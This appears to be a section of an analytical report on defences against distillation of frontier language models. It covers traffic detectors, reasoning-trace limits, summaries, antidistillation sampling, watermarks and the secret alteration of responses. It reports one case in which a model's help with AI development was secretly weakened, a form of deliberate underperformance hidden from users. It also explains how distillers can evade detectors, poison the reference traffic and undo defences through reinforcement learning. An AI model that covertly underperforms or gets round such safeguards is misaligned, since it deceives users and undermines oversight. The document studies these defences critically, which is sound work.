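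Larger windows made attacks much easier to detect, as expected from the evidence sum. When attack prompts made up 5% of the window, Liu and colleagues caught 1.2% of 100-prompt windows and 74.4% of 1,500-prompt windows on five of the fourteen combinations. An account with 56 requests could not fill even the smaller window, and a provider would have to combine about 27 such accounts to fill the larger one. If the provider chose those accounts at random, the distiller's prompts might fall well below 5% of the total.

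An attacker can also adapt by selecting prompts that look more like legitimate traffic. In one experiment, where the student learned to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, this reduced the share of windows with 5% attack prompts that the detector caught from 84% to 70% or 78%, depending on the selection method. The detector still caught every window with at least 10%. The student's accuracy fell from 76% to about 67%, a loss of roughly a third of its advantage over guessing. This fits Khilar's finding that campaigns which blended in taught a student less maths. But Liu and his co-authors point out that a stronger attacker could choose from more prompts or rewrite them, so hiding may reduce the student's accuracy less than it did in their experiment.

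The most serious practical weakness is the need for clean historical traffic. The researchers mixed attack prompts into the supposedly legitimate collection and repeated the tests.

| Attack prompts in the historical traffic | Legitimate windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% |

If 5% of the detector's reference traffic consists of attack prompts, it classifies clean traffic as unusual and a window with the same proportion of attack prompts as normal. A provider that has already suffered a large campaign without noticing could easily build this mistake into its detector. To avoid it, the provider would need reference traffic from customers it trusts.

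Legitimate traffic also changes on its own, for example when a new customer brings a new kind of work, so the provider has to keep updating the reference. The tests did not cover long conversations or the use of software tools, which are important gaps because agentic coding was one of the main targets in the campaigns Anthropic reported. A real provider would also have information that the tests did not use, including timestamps and account records. The detector flags a whole window of requests, so someone still has to work out which ones came from the distiller.

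### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

Anthropic described a combination of these approaches on 12 October 2026 in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* divides the measures into limits on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier, and restrictions on persistent abusers.

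The limits on moving reasoning matter because agents work in many steps. A customer's software normally sends the earlier conversation back with each new request, and Claude can continue a task more easily if its earlier reasoning is still available. But if a trace can move freely, a distiller can also take it to an account or model where it is easier to extract. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* (in French) lists the new rules:

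- With Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created since 31 August cannot change certain parts of the earlier context.
- Older Claude models, which have weaker protections, cannot read traces from the recent ones.
- With Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the trace.

These rules work without Anthropic having to identify a distiller. But the first applies only to newer accounts, presumably to avoid breaking existing customers' software. If older accounts really are exempt, they will be more valuable to a proxy network.

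The classifier looks for direct and indirect attempts to make Claude reveal its full reasoning. Internal and external testers tried to get past it, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic considers the system "roughly as robust" as its safeguards against helping to build biological weapons.

The effect of a false positive rate of just under 0.1% depends on how a customer uses the model. If the classifier blocked 0.1% of legitimate requests at random, someone who asked ten questions a day would be blocked about once every three months. An agent that made 200 requests per job would be blocked at least once in 18% of its jobs. Real errors are unlikely to be random and would probably fall mostly on people with legitimate reasons to ask about a model's reasoning, such as researchers who study it.

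Anthropic responds to persistent abuse with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. KultureGeek reports that the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign began. At the rate of Alibaba's reported peak day, a distiller could still send about 250,000 requests in two hours. The ban would stop a campaign on the scale of those reported in September, but the distiller might already have enough responses for a useful training set if the other safeguards let them through.

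Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers, to make repeated attempts expensive. It charges only when it estimates that the filter is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. If Anthropic charges only for the prompt, a blocked request of 1,000 tokens would cost one cent at Fable 5's launch price, and 100,000 failed attempts would cost $1,000. A large developer could afford that, though prompts that include long documents or earlier work would cost much more. Legitimate customers whose requests are blocked by mistake under this policy are charged too.

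### What the 90 to 99% measures

The claimed fall of 90% to 99% comes from Anthropic's own unaudited count of the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted on its platform. Anthropic calls the evidence "early", but it also summarises the result as a fall of more than 90% in "the rate of distillation". That is a much broader claim, because a distiller who gives up on reasoning traces can still distil by training on final answers.

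Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Suppose distillers used to obtain 100 million reasoning tokens a day, all of which Anthropic detected, and now obtain 5 million that it detects and 20 million by a method it hasn't discovered. Anthropic would report a fall of 95%, although the true fall was 75%. As KultureGeek points out, Anthropic's figures also don't show whether the distillers have stopped or moved to other providers.

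The harm to distillers may be proportionally smaller than the fall in tokens. A campaign that would have collected 800,000 traces, about as many examples as DeepSeek used for R1, would get 80,000 after a 90% cut and 8,000 after a 99% cut. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 well-chosen traces, but they picked them from 59,000, and a distiller with only 8,000 would have fewer to choose from.

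The defences also cost Anthropic money. It says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At Fable 5's launch prices, each trillion would bring in $10 million if it were all input and $50 million if all output, though much of this traffic probably went to cheaper models. Some customers also had to adapt their software to the new handling of reasoning. Anthropic's willingness to lose revenue and inconvenience customers suggests it takes the threat seriously, but outsiders can't tell from this how accurately it identified the traffic it refused.

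### OpenAI's test of protected reasoning

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an even larger improvement, though on a different kind of measure. In an internal test, automated attackers that adapted their methods as they went tried to recover the reasoning a model had produced for an earlier prompt. On average, they succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones.

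Anthropic counted what real distillers obtained, whereas OpenAI measured how often simulated attacks worked, so the two results are not comparable. With OpenAI's approach, the tester knows about every attempt, including the successful ones, but real attackers may use methods the automated ones did not. The model changed along with the safeguards, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

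If every attempt has the same 0.2% chance of success, a distiller would need about 500 attempts for each trace, compared with fewer than two before. A provider that charged one cent for each failed attempt would add about $5 to the cost of a trace, or $4 million for 800,000 traces, and the distiller would have to make about 400 million attempts without losing its accounts. But an average of 0.2% could also mean that one method in 500 works every time and the rest never do, in which case a distiller who found that method would use it for every trace.

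OpenAI combines adversarial testing, model training, classifiers, API restrictions, and investigations of coordinated attempts. It says the new safeguards are closer to those it uses for biology and cybersecurity. Like Anthropic, it has concentrated on the reasoning trace.

### Sharing evidence between companies

A distiller can also spread requests over several providers, which divides the evidence just as spreading them over several accounts does. If 1,000 requests carrying 0.01 nats of evidence each are split equally among four companies, each company has 2.5 nats, enough to multiply the odds of extraction by about 12. Together the companies have 10 nats, enough to multiply the odds by about 22,000.

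The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese developers deliberately divide their work in this way and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. The agencies recommend comparing activity across model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators. Anthropic, which already shares its technical indicators, repeated in October that developers and cloud platforms need to work together, according to The Tribune.

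Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also working together. The news site FoxxeLabs, in *Three AI Giants Launch Joint Defense Against Adversarial Distillation*, says that they are doing so through the Frontier Model Forum and that Microsoft is taking part. FoxxeLabs is a minor outlet, and it doesn't support its claim that distillation costs American companies billions of dollars a year. Neither report gives the number of campaigns the companies have found by working together.

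One company's evidence corroborates another's only if they obtained it separately. If Anthropic warns OpenAI about an address and OpenAI bans the account because of the warning, the ban does not confirm that Anthropic was right. Sharing evidence can also spread mistakes, so a legitimate customer wrongly linked to a campaign might lose access to several providers at once.

Even good cooperation would leave distillers some alternatives. Interconnects describes most distillation as "rather benign" data processing that many APIs can do, though one is usually best. A distiller blocked by the large American companies could use a weaker model from another provider, or run an open model on their own computers, where no provider would see the requests.

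### What remains hard to see

An extraction classifier has little to detect when a distiller wants only final answers. For example, a distiller who asks for a computer program and trains on the code has not tried to obtain protected reasoning. The provider then has to rely on account records and patterns of use. Training without reasoning traces made Jiang's student model much worse at maths but no worse at programming.

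OpenAI accounts for these losses in its research on whether distillation transfers dangerous skills. As a baseline, it used what customers normally see: final responses, reasoning summaries, and tool use. It studied how much more cyber capability a student gains from the exact traces. OpenAI warns that a student trained on many harmless coding answers might learn skills also useful for cyberattacks. Protecting the traces does not stop a student from learning from the baseline material.

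Live customer traffic is harder to recognise because real people wrote the prompts, which need not share a template, and each account can look like it belongs to an ordinary light user. Anthropic did identify some of the requests that Moonshot allegedly forwarded, but useful evidence is more likely to come from how the accounts were set up, or from details that reveal which service the customers thought they were using, than from the questions themselves.

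Purchased chat logs give the provider even less evidence. A customer might ask Claude to plan a holiday, and a reseller might sell the exchange to a developer six months later. The customer's request looks like any other holiday request, so any signal based on his behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1. The provider can look for resellers and ban them, which may stop them collecting more logs, but it cannot recall the logs they have already sold.

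The limits on moving reasoning still help in these cases, because a log or a forwarded response normally contains only what the customer could see. If the trace stays hidden, the developer who buys the log or forwards the request gets only the answer and perhaps a summary, even if the provider never finds out.

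## Making outputs less useful for training

A provider does not have to identify distillers if the text it sends to everyone is poor data for training a student model. But customers pay for that text, so it must still be useful to them. The provider can leave out part of a response, rewrite the response, or change how the model chooses each token. The last two are forms of output perturbation, which means altering responses to make them worse training data while keeping them useful to readers.

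### Summarising the reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic return the model's final answer unchanged but replace its reasoning trace with a summary. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) cites a leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The leaked code showed that Anthropic summarised the reasoning between an agent's actions and silently added descriptions of fake tools to the model's instructions. The fake tools were presumably meant to mislead a student model trained on those sessions.

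A summary still shows which steps the model took, and a student model can learn a lot from that. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small student models on material derived from the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. After further reinforcement learning, the students did about as well at maths as students trained on the full traces of the Claude and GPT models. There were no full Gemini traces for comparison.

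This is plausible because reinforcement learning only needs the student to succeed sometimes. Suppose the student solves a hard problem once in 200 attempts, so a batch of 16 attempts has an 8% chance of including a correct one. If training on summaries raised its success rate to one in 20, that chance would be 56%. If training on full traces raised the rate to one in 10, the chance would be 81%. These success rates are invented, but they illustrate how mediocre training data can provide much of the benefit of good data.

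The experiments covered only maths and used students with at most 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a large developer's model. If it does, Anthropic's and OpenAI's controls on reasoning traces protect less than the companies hope, because the summary remains visible. A provider could put less in the summary, or even in the answer, but Javaheri and colleagues point out that this would also hurt honest users. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs all its steps, just as a distiller does.

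### Sampling tokens that teach badly

In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed leaving the trace visible but choosing its tokens so that a student learns the wrong things from it. The provider doesn't know which student model a distiller will use, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy, as a stand-in. The provider also picks a skill to protect, such as maths, and a loss ℓ that is high when the proxy is bad at that skill.

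Suppose the proxy has parameters θ and takes one small training step on a token x. The harm that this token does is the change in the loss:

Δ(x) = ℓ(θ + η∇log p(x | θ)) − ℓ(θ)

Here p is the probability the proxy gives to the token, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, and η is the step size. If Δ is positive, training on x makes the proxy worse at maths. But calculating Δ directly would take a separate training step and a full maths test for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher generated a token.

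Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For a very small step, the harm per unit of step size is the inner product of two gradients:

∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log p(x | θ)

An inner product is the same in either order. So the provider does not need to push the proxy towards each token and see how its maths suffers. It can make the proxy slightly worse at maths once, and see which tokens the worse version prefers:

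h(x) = [log p(x | θ + εg) − log p(x | θ)] / ε

where g is ∇ℓ(θ) and ε is a small number, 0.0001 in their experiments. The provider calculates g once and saves both versions of the proxy. Each version then has to run only once per token of text to give a harm score h for the whole vocabulary. The teacher draws its next token with probability proportional to

exp(log q(x)/T + λh(x))

where q is the teacher's own probability and T is the temperature. The number λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0 the teacher samples normally, and a higher λ favours harmful tokens more.

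The soup example shows the effect. Suppose the harm scores are −0.5 for "hot", 0.5 for "salty", 0 for "thin" and 1 for "purple", and the temperature is 1. (The scores and strengths are invented.)

| Next word | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 60% | 37% | 3% | 0% |
| salty | 30% | 51% | 76% | 17% |
| thin | 9% | 9% | 3% | 0% |
| purple | 1% | 3% | 19% | 83% |

The teacher usually generates "the soup was too salty" at λ = 1, which is good English, but "the soup was too purple" at λ = 10.

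Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with a 7-billion-parameter teacher that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen proxy and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. The method harmed the student even though the student and the defender's proxy came from different model families. For comparison, they also degraded the text by raising the teacher's sampling temperature. The teacher's accuracy then had to fall to 20% before a student trained on its text did worse than one with no distillation. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher could make the student do worse than that baseline while still getting 70% right.

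This is a much better trade-off, but the teacher still loses a lot of accuracy. Libon and colleagues report that the student's accuracy falls by roughly 40% when the teacher's falls by 20%. Few customers would accept a model that much worse at maths.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect much of the damage to the text. In one published sample, from a setting where the teacher scored 70.8%, the trace for a question about a painter's sales repeats the word "fiber" several times and includes a claim that the model can only provide a certain kind of web request. The response then gives the correct answer of $1,200. Another sample, from a milder setting where the teacher scored 82%, is readable apart from an odd reference to "Stingy Betty" near the end.

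Later researchers found the same problem. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports traces that switch to another language even though the question was in English, and argues that evaluations should measure fluency as well as accuracy. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found nonsense words and loops of repeated tokens. It also criticises DOGe, a related defence that fine-tunes the teacher itself, for producing traces that abruptly change topic.

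A provider that hides its traces would have little reason to spoil them, even though customers would never see the resulting flaws. It would have to apply the defence to the final answer instead, where readers would mind these flaws most.

### Rewriting what the teacher wrote

A provider can instead let the teacher finish and have a model rewrite the result. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of rewriting traces while keeping them coherent and the answers correct. They report that simply instructing a language model to rewrite the traces made them much less useful for training students, while the teacher's performance stayed the same or even improved.

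*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) also proposes changing the style of the text instead of optimising its tokens. It relies on earlier evidence that student models get much of their improvement in reasoning from copying the teacher's style. If so, a provider could make outputs less useful for training without changing their content.

Rewording alone, however, seems to have no effect. Jiang's *DistillGuard*, which compared training on full reasoning with training on final answers alone, tested nine versions of four defences. In three versions, a separate model reworded each response lightly, moderately or heavily. In another three, the teacher deliberately gave wrong answers to 5%, 15% or 30% of prompts. Jiang also tested removing the reasoning and cutting responses off after 512 or 1,024 tokens.

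Jiang scored each defence with two ratios:

DE = student's score with the defence / student's score without it

DC = 1 − (teacher's score with the defence / teacher's score without it)

DE stands for distillation effectiveness, and DC measures the harm to honest users. A provider wants both to be low. The table gives the student's percentage scores in maths and programming, its score out of 10 for conversation, and the averages of DE and DC across the three tests.

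| Defence | Maths | Programming | Conversation | DE | DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Moderate paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 1.01 | 0.07 |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
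| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 512-token limit | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 1,024-token limit | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Removing the reasoning was the only defence that had a large effect, and only on maths. Jiang concludes that defences of this kind are generally insufficient, because a response that is useful to a customer is also useful to a student. When the teacher got 30% of its answers wrong on purpose, its maths score fell by nearly a quarter, but the student's fell by only about one point. Paraphrasing broke some of the teacher's code, which hurt customers without hurting the student.

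The conclusion is probably right about paraphrasing, but the ratios make it look more certain than it is. DE compares two distilled students and ignores how well the student performed before distillation. If a student scores 64% before distillation and 68% after, a defence that removed the entire gain would still have a DE of 0.94, which looks like a failure. Jiang's student was already capable, so there may have been little gain for any defence to remove. Reporting how much of the improvement survives would be more informative.

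The figures for removing the reasoning are also strange. The teacher's maths score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, although Jiang removed the working only after the teacher had finished, which shouldn't change the answer. Perhaps the removal often lost or garbled the answer too. If so, the student trained on damaged answers, and its score of 31.4% exaggerates what a provider could achieve by hiding reasoning. The student did worse than before distillation, so a distiller who tested it would throw the data away.

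Jiang acknowledges other limits. The teacher and student models both came from the Qwen family, which may make copying easier. The simulated distiller asked each question once and trained on every answer without filtering, so a more careful distiller would do better. *DistillGuard* did not test antidistillation sampling.

### How capable a distiller to assume

Claims that a defence works depend on what the evaluation allows the distiller to do. Libon and colleagues propose stating this in three parts. The query budget is the number of requests the distiller can send, and the data budget is the number of different prompts they have. A distiller with 20,000 queries and 5,000 prompts, for example, can send each prompt four times. The interface profile describes what the API accepts, what the provider does to the response, and what the API returns.

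They applied this framework to antidistillation sampling with the original models and 5,231 school maths problems. They chose five strengths that left the teacher at least 70% accurate.

| Assumption about the distiller | Verdict on the defence |
|---|---|
| One query per prompt, and no processing of the text | At higher strengths, distillation leaves the student worse than before |
| The same queries, with simple processing on the distiller's own computers | Distillation improves the student at all five strengths |
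| At least twice as many queries as prompts | Almost no protection at the three lowest strengths |
| A larger query budget and one extra input feature in the API | Almost no protection at any of the five strengths |

Some companies offer that extra feature, but Anthropic removed it from Claude starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The same defence could therefore be more useful at one company than at another, and a provider would have to retest it whenever its API changed.

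Libon and colleagues give the attacker what they call a matched-utility budget, to answer the objection that an evaluation can make any defence fail if the attacker's budget is big enough. A defence that makes the teacher less accurate also forces honest customers to ask again. If the teacher is right 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, a customer needs an average of 1.43 attempts to get a correct answer. There is little reason to assume that a distiller would ask fewer times. At the higher defence strengths, this modest budget was enough to undo nearly all of the defence's effect.

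Evaluations also tend to stop too early, before the reinforcement learning that developers now normally do after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues used antidistillation sampling at strengths that cut their teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%, then trained a very small student on each set of traces. The defence seemed to work straight after distillation. But after reinforcement learning, the students from the 10% and 30% settings had almost caught up with one trained on clean traces, and did better than a student that had skipped distillation. The damage lasted only at the 86% setting, where the teacher was nearly useless to everyone.

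This doesn't prove that every form of output perturbation will fail, but a company or regulator should not rely on one just because it passed a test against a distiller who made no effort to get around it. Libon and colleagues warn that such a defence could be worse than none if it discourages people from looking for a better one.

### Whether defences carry over

Distillers also differ in how they collect and use responses. Liu and colleagues tried three defences against three methods of distillation in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*. They used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, a 7-billion-parameter student and 1,000 queries each time. In plain imitation, the student trains directly on responses to a fixed set of prompts. The follow-up method starts with a few questions and then builds new ones. Preference training teaches the student to prefer the teacher's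 response to its own. The table shows the student's average accuracy on six tests.

| Distillation method | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| Follow-up questions | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Preference training | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the student's score by 3.5 points when the distiller used follow-up questions, but it slightly helped the student in preference training. Trace rewriting lowered accuracy in all three cases, but by less than one point each time. Ma and colleagues reported a much stronger effect for trace rewriting, their own method.

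The benchmark may be a little unfair to these defences. Four-fifths of the prompts in its pool came from ordinary chatbot conversations, whereas Savani and colleagues designed their method to protect long reasoning traces. A thousand exchanges may also have taught the students too little for a defence to make much difference. Still, a provider can't choose which prompts or training method a distiller uses, so a defence that works only in its original setting is of little use.

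### Watermarks

Watermarking puts a hidden statistical pattern in the teacher's text. A student trained on that text may pick up the pattern, which would show where its training data came from. Watermarking isn't meant to make the student worse.

In a common design, a secret key and the last few tokens select a share γ of the vocabulary as favoured, and the teacher chooses favoured tokens a little more often than it otherwise would. The selection changes from one token to the next, so a reader notices nothing. To test a suspected student, the provider has it write T tokens and counts the number G that were favoured. A student that had never seen the watermark should produce about γT. The test statistic is

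z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

A faint pattern can be strong evidence if there is enough text. If a quarter of the vocabulary is favoured and 27% of a student's tokens are favoured, the z-score is 1.5 after 1,000 tokens, which could easily be chance. After 10,000 tokens it is 4.6, which should happen by chance about twice in a million tests.

Ma and colleagues also used their rewriting method to embed watermarks, which they detected in students "with essentially no false alarms". The benchmark by Liu and colleagues gave far less encouraging results. It compared students trained on text marked with one watermark, Radioactivity, with students trained on unmarked text. The table shows the p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong if the student had never seen the watermark.

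| Distillation method | Trained on unmarked text | Trained on marked text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Follow-up questions | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |
| Preference training | 0.028 | 0.18 |

The test did not detect the watermark in plain imitation or preference training. With follow-up questions, the evidence seemed overwhelming, but it was almost exactly as strong for the student that had never seen the watermark. A company that tested only the suspected student would have confidently made a false accusation. One possible explanation is that the student kept repeating phrases that happened to contain favoured tokens, and the formula counted every repeat as independent evidence.

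The benchmark used only 1,000 queries, and larger campaigns might leave a clearer pattern. But the result shows that a provider can't rely on a tiny p-value alone and also needs to run the test on similar models that did not train on its text.

The same benchmark tested whether copies could be recognised without a watermark, by checking how often a model gave the same answers as the teacher to 508 exam questions. The three distilled students generally matched the teacher less often than four supposedly unrelated models did. However, one of those four was a smaller Qwen model from the same generation as the teacher, so its similar answers are not surprising.

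A reliable watermark would be useful in disputes like the one over Kimi K3, but it wouldn't show how the developer got the text, which could have come from public web pages or purchased logs. Someone could also imitate a watermark to make a rival look guilty. And the provider can run the test only after the student model has been trained.

### Altering responses in secret

The defences so far treat all customers alike. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI instead recommend that American companies "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" to make distillation less worthwhile. A provider could then use changes too damaging to apply to everyone, such as strong antidistillation sampling. But it would have to detect distillers first, and customers it wrongly flagged would receive the altered responses.

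Providers have a reasonable case for altering responses secretly. A distiller who sees a refusal knows to discard that exchange and rephrase the request. If the provider secretly alters some responses instead, the distiller can't easily tell which ones are bad, so they have to check everything, which takes time and money, or risk training on bad data. Even a distiller who never receives an altered response might have to pay for the checking.

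This may not work well. The agencies themselves say that Chinese developers have sophisticated systems for detecting such countermeasures. Jiang's student also lost almost no skill in maths or programming when 30% of the teacher's answers were wrong. A provider could probably choose more harmful errors than Jiang's random ones, but responses that are further from the truth are easier to notice.

Secretly degrading outputs can harm customers who are wrongly suspected of distillation. An engineer who sees a refusal can rephrase the question, complain or use another model. If the provider secretly gives them worse code instead, they may put it into a product, and they can't appeal because they don't know it happened. Anthropic faced this objection when it secretly weakened Fable 5's help with AI development, and it withdrew the measure within days.

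The number of people harmed depends on the detector and on how common distillation is. Suppose a provider receives a million requests and its detector catches half of the distillation.

| Share of requests that are distillation | False positive rate | Distillation requests altered | Ordinary requests altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 5,000 | 990 |
| 1% | 1% | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 500 | 999 |
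| 0.1% | 1% | 500 | 9,990 |

If distillation makes up 1% of traffic, a provider using a detector with a 0.1% false positive rate alters its responses to five distillation requests for every ordinary one. If distillation makes up only 0.1% of traffic, a provider using the same detector alters its responses to more ordinary requests than distillation requests.

Whether five to one is good enough depends on the stakes. Let B be the benefit of altering a distiller's response, H the harm of altering an honest customer's, and P the probability that a flagged request is distillation. Altering it does more good than harm on average if PB > (1 − P)H, which means

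P > H / (B + H)

Suppose that visibly refusing an honest customer does as much harm as refusing a distiller does good. The provider should then refuse when P is above 50%. If secretly worsening an answer does nine times as much harm to an honest customer and no more good against a distiller, P has to exceed 90%. If secrecy also triples the benefit, the threshold is 75%. In the first row of the table, P is 83%, which would justify a visible refusal but would justify a secret alteration only if secrecy made the defence much more effective. In the second row, P is 34%, which justifies neither.

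Nobody has measured these harms and benefits, so the thresholds are only illustrative. But secrecy requires stronger evidence than a visible refusal unless it adds as much benefit as harm.

An average false positive rate also doesn't show which customers get flagged. In Khilar's experiments, innocent customers who tested a model on school maths were flagged about as often as distillers. Suppose a provider secretly alters a tenth of the responses an evaluator receives, and half of the altered responses that were correct become wrong. The evaluator would then publish a score of 76% for a model that should score 80%. The provider could exempt registered evaluators, but distillers would then want those accounts, and the evaluators would no longer be testing what ordinary customers receive.

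Altered responses could also reach people who have no connection with the provider. If Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, a deliberately flawed answer would have gone to the Kimi user who asked the question. Ordinary customers of a proxy network could receive flawed answers in the same way.

A provider acting on suspicion could reduce these harms by withholding material instead of falsifying it. For example, it could give a suspected account a shorter summary of the reasoning and leave the final answer unchanged. A wrongly suspected customer would lose some explanation but still get a correct answer. This would harm a distiller less than an undetected false answer would, and the distiller could still train on the final answers.
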